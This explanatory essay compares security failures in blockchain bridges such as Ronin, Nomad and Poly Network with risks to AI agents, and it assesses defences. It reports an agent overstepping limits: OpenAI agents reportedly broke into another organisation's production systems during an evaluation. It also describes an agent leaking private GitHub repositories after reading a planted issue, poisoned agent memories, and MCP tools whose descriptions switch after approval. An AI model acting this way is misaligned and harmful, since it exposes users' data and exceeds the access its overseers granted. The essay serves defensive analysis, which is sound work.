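Reviewing memories before the agent saves them is hard. Karunanidhi added plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, until they made up 1.2% of the stored memories. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of the 360 false statements, because they contained no instructions to detect. Asking the user could work for personal facts, such as the number of playlists, but would cause many interruptions.

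Conversation summaries are even harder to review. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that saved memories pass through a point where software can check each one, whereas a summariser has to process the whole conversation at once. Dash and colleagues propose filters that would at least keep trusted and untrusted text separate during summarising.

Reviews can also reject good memories. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. In one defence, a model judged each memory when it was about to be used. This defence withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled rejections. Accuracy did not measurably fall. The test did not measure the downsides of origin checks, because the data had no origin labels and the software treated every message as the user's.

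Expiry dates would limit how long a false memory can do harm, but real preferences would expire too. *Forget to Improve* (2026) takes a more selective approach, scoring entries by how valuable they seem and dropping the lowest. Attacks still succeeded about 80% of the time when the score ignored where entries came from, because the false ones looked useful. Including origin in the score reduced the presence of false entries already in memory to a fifth of its earlier level within three rounds, while genuine entries stayed.

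Deleting a known false memory may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can write new memories that repeat it. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned text, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved the attacker's text got at least some of it from these later memories, depending on the memory system. To delete them all, the software needs a record of which memories came from which.

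## Privileged keys and borrowed authority

A false memory about where to send money is harmless in an agent that can't make payments. To do damage, an attacker also needs some authority, such as a key that releases a bridge's funds or a token that opens a user's mailbox. The attacker may steal that authority, which is easier if one person or company controls everything needed to use it, or trick its rightful holder into using it on the attacker's behalf. News reports tend to call both a "compromised key", but they need different fixes.

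### Ronin's fifth signature

Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, its bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators to release funds, and Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine. ForkLog reported that the attack began with phishing. Ronin's postmortem, *Back to Building*, explains that the attacker gained an employee's access and used it to reach the company's validators, which left the attacker one signature short.

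The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. Ronin's *Community Alert* traces this to November 2021, when Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and Axie DAO let it sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March, the attacker used that permission from inside Sky Mavis's systems to get Axie DAO's signature.

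Ahmadvand and colleagues describe the attacker as holding five keys. Ronin's own account suggests that the attacker controlled four validators and used a leftover permission to obtain a fifth signature. The difference matters for the repair, because the permission would still have worked even if Axie DAO had locked its key in a vault. Fortune (2022) reported that nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't.

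Sky Mavis responded by adding two validators and planned to have 21 within three months, according to ForkLog. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) gives a later goal of 100. How much the extra validators help depends on who runs them. An invented example illustrates how much the arrangement of keys matters. Suppose a thief has a one-in-20 chance of breaking into any given key holder, independently of the others.

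| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can approve a release | Keys the bridge can do without |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 in 20 | 0 |
| 2-of-5, separate holders | 1 in 44 | 3 |
| 4-of-5, separate holders | 1 in 33,000 | 1 |
| 5-of-9, separate holders | 1 in 30,000 | 4 |
| 5-of-9, one company able to produce five signatures | 1 in 20 | 4 |

The last row roughly describes Ronin. Its multisig looked strong, but breaking into one company was enough to defeat it, so the other four validators added no protection against that theft.

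### Harmony, Multichain and ioTube

Harmony's Horizon bridge, in the second row of the table, lost about $100 million in June 2022. Halborn explains that the thief needed only two of five keys. The keys were encrypted, so the thief must also have found a way to decrypt them. The FBI later blamed the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, according to CFR's *Targeting of Harmony cryptocurrency bridge* (2023).

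A 2-of-5 multisig sounds much safer than a single key, but in the example it cuts the risk only by about half, because any two of the five will do. Harmony could have required four of its five signatures, at the price of a stuck bridge if two signers lost their keys. It had some warning. The Record's *FBI investigating $100 million theft from blockchain company Harmony* mentions an expert who had predicted a nine-figure theft if two signers fell, and quotes a developer who asked publicly on 1 April how the bridge stored its keys. (The Record counts four signers, not five.)

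Splitting a key into shares protects against someone who breaks into one server, but not against someone who controls all the servers. Multichain's validators each held a share of one key, through multi-party computation, but Ahmadvand and colleagues note that one party controlled the entire signing system and could move the funds alone. Multichain's team said in July 2023 that the servers ran in its chief executive's personal cloud account, and that Chinese police had detained him in May. About $126 million left the bridge in July, and it is still not publicly clear who moved it.

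In the most recent and simplest of these cases, in February 2026, an attacker obtained the private key that controlled the validator contract on the Ethereum side of ioTube, a bridge run by IoTeX. Samiha and colleagues report that the attacker used the key to upgrade the contract and took about $4.3 million. The key was meant for managing the contract, but anyone who could replace the contract's code could also take the money. Notland and colleagues distinguish between the parties that attest to events, hold the assets and deploy new code. They point out that a leaked key usually belongs to an attester, while the money is taken from the component that holds the assets. An inventory of keys should therefore record what each key gives access to as well as what it is for.

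Ahmadvand and colleagues turn these lessons into rules for scoring a bridge. A bridge gets the lowest score if half its signers or fewer can approve a release, or if one party controls too many of the signers. Harmony fails the first test. Ronin passes it because it required five of nine signers, but it should fail the second. Of the 29 posture failures in their catalogue, 17 broke a rule about signers and 11 broke one about the keys that control upgrades or funds. The rules seem sensible, though the researchers derived them from these same hacks.

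### Hardy's compiler

In all the cases so far, someone gained control of keys or signatures that they should not have had. In a confused deputy attack, the attacker never holds the authority, but gets a program that legitimately holds it (the "deputy") to use it for them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

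Norm Hardy worked with Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the operators gave it permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

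Hardy argues that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the permission. Patching the compiler is hard because it can't refuse all writes to the system directory, since some customers might have a legitimate reason to send output there. A list of forbidden files would need updating every time someone added a sensitive file. The operating system's rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

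The underlying problem, Hardy wrote, was that the compiler "serves two masters". The customer authorized it to write the customer's files, and the operators authorized it to write statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the attack would fail without the compiler checking anything.

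### Poly Network's list of trusted keys

In August 2021, Poly Network's bridge had one contract that carried out approved messages from other chains and another that stored the public keys of the bridge's "keepers", whose signatures the bridge trusted. The first contract was allowed to change those keys, presumably so that the project could replace keepers. The sender of a message could choose which contract the first one would call, and no check stopped the sender from choosing the one that stored the keys.

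An outside attacker sent a message requesting a change to the list of keepers. The request was a genuine record from another chain, so it passed the bridge's checks, and the contract replaced the keepers with a key the attacker controlled. The attacker could then approve withdrawals and stole about $611 million, but returned nearly all of it over the following weeks.

Nobody stole a keeper's key, so better protection for those keys would not have helped. Like Hardy's compiler, the contract that carried out the messages had a right that outsiders lacked, let outsiders choose the target of an action, and used its own right when acting on that target. An allowlist of the contracts and functions that messages may call would fix this fault, provided it left out the keepers' list.

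### A public comment and a private repository

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's idea to AI agents and predicts that they "will proliferate confusable deputies at superhuman rates". A demonstration from May 2025 illustrates the problem on GitHub, a website where developers keep code in public and private repositories. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work there for a user.

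The security company Invariant Labs set up an account with a public repository and private ones. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by posting an "issue", and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, it read the planted one, collected information from the private repositories and published it in the public one.

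Invariant Labs' demonstration used a prompt injection, but the damage came from what the agent's credentials allowed. The NSA explains that users grant the GitHub tools blanket access, which may let the tools read and write in every repository. It says this access helped "malicious or compromised tools" leak private content, but the tools in the demonstration were genuine and worked properly. Only the text was malicious, so vetting the tools would not have helped.

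Semgrep draws the link between Hardy's compiler and agents. Adding Poly Network means setting a third published case beside them.

| | Hardy's compiler | Poly Network | GitHub demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The contract that carried out messages | The agent |
| The authority it already had | Writing in the system directory | Changing the list of keepers | Reading private repositories and writing in public ones |
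| What the outsider supplied | The name of a file | The target and content of a call | Text in a public issue |
| What followed | The company lost its billing records | The bridge trusted the attacker's key | Private information became public |

The agent's case is harder to fix. The compiler and the contract each accepted a target at a known point, where a programmer could add a check. The agent's model chose the target after reading text that mixed the user's words with a stranger's. The user might also have wanted each of the agent's actions at another time.

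### Stolen tokens from a sales chatbot

Attackers can take an agent's authority without interacting with its model. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It uses a token from each company to connect to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens from Drift's systems and spent about ten days copying data out of Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers said the theft might affect more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys that would let them into other systems.

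A perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers bypassed the model. The theft is more like Ronin's than the GitHub demonstration. Breaking into one supplier gave the attackers access to hundreds of customers, and Salesforce received requests with valid tokens, just as Ronin's contract received valid signatures. Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August.

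### What MCP requires

MCP's rules for credentials build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing a password. The application, in this case the agent, receives an access token and sends it with every request. This is less secure than a bridge signer's practice of keeping the private key and sending only signatures, because anyone who obtains a copy of the token can usually use it.

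Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for the calendar assistant would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant's client contacts the calendar server without a token. The server refuses, says where to get a token, and should list the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs.
2. The client opens the user's browser at an authorisation server, which asks the user to approve.
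3. The authorisation server sends back a code. The client exchanges it for a token and proves that it is the same client that started the process.
4. The client sends the token with each request, and the calendar server checks it every time.

The calendar server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server, then applies the token's scopes and the server's own rules. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, stresses that the server doesn't issue the token.

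Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to name the server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't collect tokens that work elsewhere. Servers must reject tokens that weren't issued for them. A bridge contract similarly needs to check that a message's destination matches its own identity.

The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. Suppose the calendar server relies on another company's service to store its calendars. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several objections to forwarding the token. The calendar server may have limits and checks that someone could bypass by using the token directly with the other company. That company's logs may show the wrong party making the request. A thief with a stolen token could use the calendar server as a relay. Model Context Protocol's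 *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires a separate token for the second service.

A related problem arises when one MCP server connects many users and client applications to the same outside service. The service may treat all the clients as a single application. If it has a record that a user approved that application, it may not ask again when a hostile new client connects, and that client can then get into the user's account. MCP's documents call this the "confused deputy problem", using the phrase much more narrowly than Hardy did. To prevent it, the server must keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and ask the user about any new client before contacting the outside service.

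The July 2026 revision tightened these rules. If an authorisation server identifies itself in its reply, the client must check that it is the intended server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) also bars clients from reusing their own credentials with a different authorisation server. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can allow or block particular tools without reading the whole message.

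Some gaps remain. Authorisation is still optional, as it was in the November 2025 rules published by the Model Context Protocol (2025) project. In May 2026, when those rules were current, the NSA complained that MCP recommended token expiry and rotation but didn't require them. The July text still only recommends short-lived access tokens. Clients use refresh tokens to get new access tokens, and the July text does require authorisation servers to rotate these refresh tokens if the client can't keep a secret of its own, as with a desktop application.

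Scopes can also build up. A client should request only the scopes it needs, but if the server doesn't specify them, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When a later step needs more, the client should ask for a new token that covers both the old and new permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that long tasks may need extra privileges as new information comes in, and that users would tire of being asked for the same permission repeatedly. But an assistant that needed to send only one email may still be able to send email hours later. This is a little like Axie DAO's forgotten permission, although here the user has approved each addition and the token may expire.

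The calendar server still can't identify whose words led to a call. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent could have followed all these rules and still published the private information.

### Testing the remedies

The table gives a rough judgement of what four common remedies would have done in five of the cases.

| Case | More independent approvers | Credentials that expire soon | Narrower permissions | Authority for one request only |
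|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | Would have made the theft much harder | Would have removed the fifth signature | Could have excluded withdrawals from Axie DAO's permission | Would have removed the fifth signature |
| Harmony | Would have made the theft much harder | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Poly Network | No effect | No effect | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
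| Drift | Could have blocked large exports | Could have shortened the theft | Would have reduced the data taken | Would have left few tokens worth stealing |
| GitHub demonstration | Depends on what the approver sees | No effect | Would have stopped it if the task needed only one repository | Would have stopped it |

Expiry works best on permissions that people forget. If Axie DAO had granted permission for 30 days at a time, that permission would have lapsed long before March, unless someone kept renewing it out of habit. Expiry also makes lost credentials less useful to attackers. Lee and Lee cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into another organisation's production systems partly by using publicly exposed credentials. Expired credentials would not have worked. But expiry does nothing against a misled deputy, which misuses a credential while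 it is still valid. The GitHub agent, for example, needed its token for only a few minutes. A short-lived access token is also poor protection if the thief takes the refresh token stored beside it.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from both theft and misuse. GitHub lets users restrict a token to chosen repositories, and an agent with access only to the public one would have had nothing private to leak. MCP's guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions and adding others when the agent first needs them. But useful jobs often need a dangerous combination of permissions. A developer might well want an agent to read private code to answer a public question.

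The right to change permissions needs particular care. Poly Network's bridge let a message change whose messages it would trust. Lee and Lee propose the general principle that an agent should be subject to permission rules but never set them. Their design lets an agent draft a rule, but only a human can put it into effect. In their tests, six of 90 small edits to a data-sharing agreement only reclassified a field, for example as less sensitive. All six changed which requests the system allowed, but a program that looked for changes in the text of the rules missed them all. Anything the rules refer to therefore needs the same protection as the rules.

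Authority tied to one request comes closest to Hardy's capabilities. If the user asks about the issues in one repository, the software could grant permission to read only that repository and withdraw it afterwards. Invariant Labs suggested a simpler rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Louck's single-use payment approvals apply the same idea to an agent's memory.

Someone still has to translate the user's request into permissions, and this has to happen before the model reads the issues, as in CaMeL, because otherwise the planted text can influence the result. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control but can't prevent every confused deputy attack. A program that properly holds two capabilities can still let an outsider's input decide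 how it uses them. An agent with permission to read a private repository and post in a public one has this weakness.

Lee and Lee name another problem that their design does not solve. An agent may reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. They think this may be the most important threat they list, since planning agents are meant to break goals into permitted steps.

### Why dividing a key doesn't stop a misled deputy

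A multisig makes theft harder only if the approvers would refuse a thief who asked them openly. Harmony's approvers presumably would have refused, so the thief had to steal their keys. At Poly Network, the keepers signed to confirm that records from another chain were genuine, and the attacker's request was a genuine record. Requiring more keepers to sign, or even all of them, would not have stopped the attack, because they would have honestly signed the same message. KelpDAO's verifier instead signed a false report, but its signing keys also stayed safe.

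The same applies to an agent. A company could divide its GitHub credential among five machines and require all five to approve each action. Someone who broke into one machine could not use the credential. But if each machine approved any properly formed request from the agent, a planted issue would work as well as before, and the log would show five approvals.

Additional approvers help prevent misuse only if they examine the request itself and know something the deputy doesn't. The user is often the best candidate because only the user knows what they asked for. A prompt that reads "copy text from a private repository into a public one" would probably make them stop, whereas "post a comment on GitHub" gives them little information. People will read such prompts only if they are rare. Lee and Lee estimate that a shared pool would need one human approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations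 just to handle changes to permission rules. Agents make tool calls far more often than anyone changes those rules.

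## Changes made after trust was granted

When a user approves a single tool call, the approval covers an action that is about to happen, but most approvals last much longer. A bridge's users may rely on an audit for years, and an agent's user may connect a mail server once and never look at it again. Later, someone can change the code, the settings or a tool's description, and the old approval still applies to the new version.

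This happens because people review one version, while software usually attaches their trust to a name or an address. A proxy contract keeps its address when its owner points it to new logic, and a tool keeps its name when its author rewrites it. Settings can also change under the same name or address. KelpDAO's reported move from two verifiers to one did not change its audited code.

### Nomad's upgrade

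Nomad was a bridge run by Illusory Systems. Its contract on the destination chain handled each message in two steps. First, someone proved that the message was in a Merkle tree, and the contract stored the tree's root beside the message. Then anyone could ask the contract to process the message, and the contract checked that the stored root was on its list of accepted roots.

An unproven message had no stored root, and contracts of this kind read an empty record as zero. After an upgrade, zero was also on Nomad's list of accepted roots, according to Halborn, so every unproven message counted as proven.

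The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought a consumer protection case against the company. Halborn says the upgrade put zero on the list, a common way to initialise such a value. The FTC says instead that the entry already existed and became dangerous when it interacted with a code update of 21 June 2022. If the FTC is right, someone who reviewed only the new code or only the old setting could have found nothing wrong.

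The FTC also says that Nomad wrote the June code in response to a security audit, so an attempted fix seems to have introduced the vulnerability. Tong's *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* reports that Nomad added the faulty code after the auditors had started work. Tong calls this gap between audited and deployed code "audit drift" and found that only 18.6% of the code in the crucial contract had been audited.

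Tong thinks a researcher who knew this might have found the bug before the thieves did. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* suggests that an audit was less likely to catch it, because auditors usually assume that the deployment settings are correct. Tong's firm sells audits and CertiK sells checks of deployed contracts, so each has a commercial interest in its own diagnosis. Whichever account is correct, a much cheaper measure might have been enough. According to the FTC, Nomad mostly tested its contracts with valid messages. One test that submitted an unproven message to the upgraded contract, with its real settings, should have exposed the fault.

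The theft began on 1 August, about six weeks after the update. The contract still rejected any message it had already processed, so nobody could resubmit the first withdrawal unchanged. But a copy with a different recipient counted as a new message, and the contract paid out on it. The Record's *'Frenzied mob' steals more than $156 million from crypto platform Nomad* quotes a post about people taking $3,000 to $20,000 each this way. Hundreds of nearly identical transactions emptied the bridge of about $186 million within hours.

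The crypto exchange Coinbase later estimated that over 88% of the addresses involved belonged to copycats (Malwa, 2022, *'Copycats' Stole $88M During Nomad Exploit by Copying Attacker's Code*). The copycats took $88 million, less than half of the total, so the remaining addresses, under 12%, took most of the money. Some people withdrew funds to protect them. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, including money that these "white hat" hackers returned.

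Some observers suspected an inside job, but Sophos (2022) found no evidence for that. Illusory settled the FTC's case in December 2025. It agreed to return money to customers and set up a security programme, without admitting or denying the allegations (Bloomberg Government, *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement*, 2025).

### Ronin's missing threshold

Ronin's bridge lost over half a billion dollars to stolen keys in 2022, and it failed in a different way on 6 August 2024. The project upgraded the bridge through its governance process, and the new version misread how many operators' votes a withdrawal needed, according to the team's account in The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge* traces this to a step that should have set the operators' voting weights but never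 took effect. That left the minimum vote at zero, so any signature was enough to approve a withdrawal.

The money went to the operators of an MEV bot, a program that looks for profitable transactions and tries to get its own transactions processed first. A withdrawal limit held the amount to about $12 million. Halborn reports that the operators returned it and received a $500,000 reward. Ronin promised "intensive audits" before the next upgrade.

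Both bridges allowed withdrawals because their contracts read a missing value as zero and accepted it. Nomad checked a missing root against a list of accepted roots that included zero, and Ronin compared the votes with a minimum of zero. A contract can guard against this by refusing every withdrawal until someone has set a proper value. Ronin's approval process gave no protection, presumably because the people who approved the upgrade considered what it was meant to do rather than what its code did.

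Ahmadvand and colleagues list five incidents as initialisation or upgrade bugs. Losses totalled about $204 million, of which Nomad accounts for $190 million, and two of the five incidents caused no losses. The catalogue counts all five as code bugs but counts an upgrade made with a stolen key as a posture failure. Samiha and colleagues similarly distinguish faulty upgrades from unauthorised ones. This distinction is useful for choosing a repair, but it means neither catalogue gives a total for losses caused by changes to a bridge that people already trusted.

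### How soon the theft follows the change

In a malicious change, the attacker alters the bridge to rob it. Ahmadvand and colleagues found seven such cases in which they could establish, at least roughly, the time between the change and the theft.

| Bridge | What changed | Time until the theft | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIMO, 2025 | The contract's code | 24 seconds | $40,000 |
| Stake DAO, 2026 | The trusted counterpart on another chain | About 25 seconds after the last change | $91,000 |
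| 402bridge, 2025 | The contract's owner | Minutes | $18,000 |
| ioTube, 2026 | Control of the validator contract | At least 13 minutes | $4.4 million |
| XLink, 2024 | The contract's code | Under an hour | $4.3 million |
| Yala, 2025 | The trusted counterpart on another chain | 32 days | $7.6 million |
| EVODeFi, 2022 | Who could take the deposits | About 165 days | $66 million |

In four of the seven cases, the theft followed the change within an hour, and ioTube may be a fifth. At DIMO, a single key controlled the contract and changes took effect without delay, so the attacker replaced the code and took the money two blocks later. Ahmadvand and colleagues conclude that an alert alone comes too late.

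An alert would have come too late at DIMO, where nobody could have read it and acted within 24 seconds. But the four fast thefts account for only about 5% of the money in the table, and the two slow ones for about 89%. At Yala, someone used a leftover key to register a false counterpart, which then sat unused for a month. An alert would have left plenty of time to remove it. At EVODeFi, the catalogue attributes the theft to the operator, so alerting the operator would have been useless, though alerting depositors might have led some of them to leave. Seven cases are too few to show which pattern is typical, but they suggest that alerts are more useful than the headline finding implies.

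### Tools that change after installation

The NSA describes the same failure in agents, without mentioning bridges. The owner of an MCP server can often change what the server does, or what data it uses, after a user has approved it. Users often hear nothing about the change and get no chance to refuse it. A service that was harmless when approved could later start reading sensitive files without triggering any review.

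One of the NSA's examples is a demonstration by Invariant Labs, the company behind the GitHub demonstration. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server offered a tool with a harmless description at installation. After its second use, it switched to a description that led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The WhatsApp server had not changed, so inspecting it again would not have revealed the attack.

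In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a published package that let agents send email. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address controlled by the package's author. The author could do this without giving the agent a misleading instruction or changing the tool's description, because the tool still sent the emails agents requested.

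Third, a name can start to refer to a different tool. Some agent software looks up tools by name in both local files and public registries. The NSA warns that an attacker can publish a tool under a similar name and get the software to load that one instead. MCP clients often have no way to specify exactly which tool to use. Bridges are less exposed to this problem because they identify a counterpart by its chain and address, which nobody else can claim. At Stake DAO, the attacker had to use a privileged key to replace the address.

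### Pins, signatures and renewed approval

Developers can pin a version, so the software keeps using it until someone chooses another. They can also pin a tool's description. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* presents a program that does this by sitting between the agent and a server, recording the server's configuration on first use, and requiring manual approval for any later change. This approach, called trust on first use, does not help if the first version is already malicious.

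A signed description comes with a cryptographic signature from its author. Trail of Bits lists a proposed MCP extension that would add such signatures. The table gives a rough judgement of how each remedy would work in the three agent cases.

| Remedy | WhatsApp demonstration | Email package | Tool with a similar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | No effect if the switch was built in | Would have stopped the update | Works if the pin also names the source |
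| Pinned description | Would have stopped the switch | No effect | Works unless the attacker copies the description |
| Signed description | No effect, because the same author could sign both | No effect | Would expose the wrong author |
| Renewed approval | Depends on what the user sees | The user might see only a new version number | Works if the software notices the substitution |

A developer needs to pin both the version and the description, because pinning only one leaves one of the first two attacks open. Pinning both is still not enough when the server runs on someone else's computer, since the server's operator can change the code without publishing a new version. The agent's owner can then check only the tool's description and results, and has to limit what the tool can access.

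Signatures help least when the author is the attacker, as in the first two cases. But they give a pin something reliable to check against and make it harder for one author to impersonate another.

Renewed approval works only if the user sees the same text the model receives. Trail of Bits explains how tool descriptions can use terminal control characters to hide text from a person while leaving it readable to the model. Its program replaces these characters with visible placeholders. A good approval prompt would also highlight the differences between the old and new descriptions, because few people will reread a page of text to find one altered sentence.

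### Waiting when a repair is urgent

On a bridge, the standard protection against a malicious change is a timelock, a publicly visible delay before any upgrade takes effect. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their highest score to a delay of at least 48 hours that nobody can bypass. When they replayed past hacks in a model, combining this delay with an emergency stop cancelled the attacker's change in six hacks.

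The delay helps only if someone examines the pending change and can cancel it. At DIMO, the owner would have had two days to notice an upgrade that nobody on the team had ordered. Nomad wanted its upgrade but failed to notice the fault for six weeks. Another 48 hours would probably have made no difference unless someone had used them to test the new version.

The main objection to a delay is that it also holds up urgent repairs. With a public two-day delay, Optimism would have had to publish its repair for the counterfeit-ether bug while the rollup was still vulnerable, and attackers might have found the bug from the repair. Wormhole's corrected code was already public when it was attacked. An emergency shortcut would solve this, but a thief who stole the right key could use it too. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore give only two points out of five to a delay that a guardian can skip, the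 same score as a delay of less than an hour.

One recommendation is to give the power to stop the bridge to different keys from those that can move its assets. Defenders can then stop the bridge at once, while the repair waits out the usual delay on changes. This seems better for most bridges, although users cannot withdraw their money during the halt. The case for a fast repair is stronger for a whole rollup, where a two-day halt would be much more disruptive. Even then, a rushed repair can introduce a new flaw. Nomad's June update, which made its bridge exploitable, was also a response to a security review.

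Pinning a tool to one version can also keep out security fixes. The NSA advises organisations to patch MCP software promptly and to keep a list of the versions they run. In one of its examples, a flaw in a testing tool called MCP Inspector let attackers run their own code, and version 0.14.1 fixed it. A developer who had pinned an earlier version would have remained exposed. Someone therefore has to check for updates and decide when to move the pin. Waiting a few days to install a routine update gives others time to find a malicious change, but a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using should not wait.

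### Asking too often

Asking users to renew their approval adds to the number of prompts, and browser warnings give some idea of how people respond. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser security warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, which are often false alarms, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. In both browsers, users ignored no more than about a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. People evidently heed some warnings, and how often they do depends on the warning's design and subject.

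Bridges have an advantage here because their important settings seem to change rarely. Ahmadvand and colleagues rechecked nine bridge connections after about three weeks and found that only two of 135 assessments needed another review because something had changed. An agent connected to ten servers that each update weekly would produce 520 prompts a year, nearly all for harmless changes.

The bridge monitor built by Ahmadvand and colleagues ranks its alerts, giving low priority to changes that strengthen a bridge and high priority to those that weaken it. Agent software could similarly interrupt the user only when a tool asks for new permissions or gains a new function. Changes to a tool's description are harder to rank because a single new sentence can redirect the agent, so it would be safer to block every changed description until someone has read it.

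In a company, that reader need not be the user. The NSA suggests reviewing the code of MCP servers under the organisation's strictest audit process, running them locally where possible, and offering them to staff through an internal registry. One reviewer could then examine each update before anyone installs it, so employees would not have to judge it from a pop-up. A person using an agent at home has to rely on whoever maintains the software.

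## Limits, delays and emergency stops

Reviews, pins and approval prompts are meant to prevent attacks, while containment limits the loss when an attack succeeds. Requiring a second verifier on a bridge is prevention, because it makes theft harder. Capping the bridge's withdrawals at $1 million a day is containment, because a thief can still get in but can take less. A cap doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker will get in, so it can also help against flaws nobody has found yet.

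### A bound on the loss

Ahmadvand and colleagues give a formula for the most an attacker can take from a bridge if every release of funds draws on one shared allowance:

loss ≤ min{*V*, *C*₀ + *r*Δ}

- *V* is the value at risk, meaning everything the attacker could take if there were no limit.
- *C*₀ is the allowance available when the attack begins.
- *r* is the rate at which the allowance refills.
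- Δ is the time defenders need to detect the attack and stop the bridge.

The loss can't exceed the smaller of the two amounts in the braces. In the paper's example, the allowance is $1 million, it refills at $1 million a day, and defenders stop the bridge after one hour, or 1/24 of a day. The attacker gets at most $1 million + $1 million × 1/24, or about $1.04 million, however much the bridge holds.

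An emergency stop comes too late if a thief can take everything in one transaction, so the bridge also needs a limit. The limit alone only slows the thief down, although emptying a $540 million bridge at this rate would take about 18 months.

A limit can keep losses small even when the response is slow. Ronin's team took six days to notice the 2022 theft, Fortune reported. Under the same allowance, the thief could have taken $7 million in that time, about 1% of what Ronin lost. But if the attacker can lift the limit, the bound on losses goes back to *V*.

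### Replaying past hacks

To estimate how much these controls would have saved, Ahmadvand and colleagues built a computer model of the hacks in their catalogue and replayed them with different controls switched on. The table covers the 65 hacks in which attackers took money. The dollar figures in the last two rows follow from the reductions the paper reports.

| Controls switched on | Allowance | Stop after | Losses left ($M) | Reduction |
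|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Never | 3,522 | None |
| Limit and stop | $1M | 1 hour | 123 | 28.6-fold |
| Limit, stop and a 48-hour delay on privileged changes | $1M | 1 hour | 120 | 29.3-fold |
| All controls for posture failures, containment for code bugs | $1M | 1 hour | 33 | 105-fold |
| The same | $1M | 1 day | About 60 | 59-fold |
| The same | $5M | 1 day | About 195 | 18-fold |

Limits and stops alone remove about 97% of the modelled losses. The delay saves only another $3 million, because the limit has already capped most of the thefts that the delay would prevent. Adding posture controls, such as independent signers, stops 28 of the 29 posture failures completely. The exception is Celer, where a hijacked website sent users' payments straight to the attacker without passing through a contract that could limit them. Nearly all of the remaining $33 million in losses comes from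 36 code hacks that still succeed but take at most $1.04 million each.

The paper gives the 59-fold reduction right after the result for containment alone, but the catalogue's losses show that the figure belongs to the run with posture controls. A slower stop also can't produce a larger reduction than a faster one.

More than half of the $123 million seems to come from the EVODeFi theft. If the limit had capped every theft except Celer's, the total would have been about $58 million. The $65 million difference matches the part of EVODeFi's loss above the cap. The catalogue attributes that theft to the bridge's own operator, who could presumably have lifted any limit.

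### What the model assumes

The model assumes that every bridge stops within an hour, which was very optimistic for the early years. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) covers 183 victims of attacks on blockchain financial services up to April 2022. Of these, 87 had an emergency pause, 51 of those used it within 48 hours, and only one used it within the first hour. Response times have probably improved, and the table suggests that stopping within a day would still prevent most losses.

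A bigger problem is that the model gives every bridge the same $1 million allowance, when a large bridge might need to pay out far more than that on an ordinary day. The researchers' own scoring system gives its highest score to a daily limit of 5% of the bridge's holdings, which would be $30 million for a bridge holding $600 million. The model counts what attackers take but not the honest withdrawals that a tight limit would delay, so its results can't show which limit is best.

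The limit must also cover every route by which funds can leave. In nine of the 36 code hacks, attackers used contracts that had permission to spend tokens directly from users' wallets. A limit on the bridge's main withdrawal function would not have covered those transfers.

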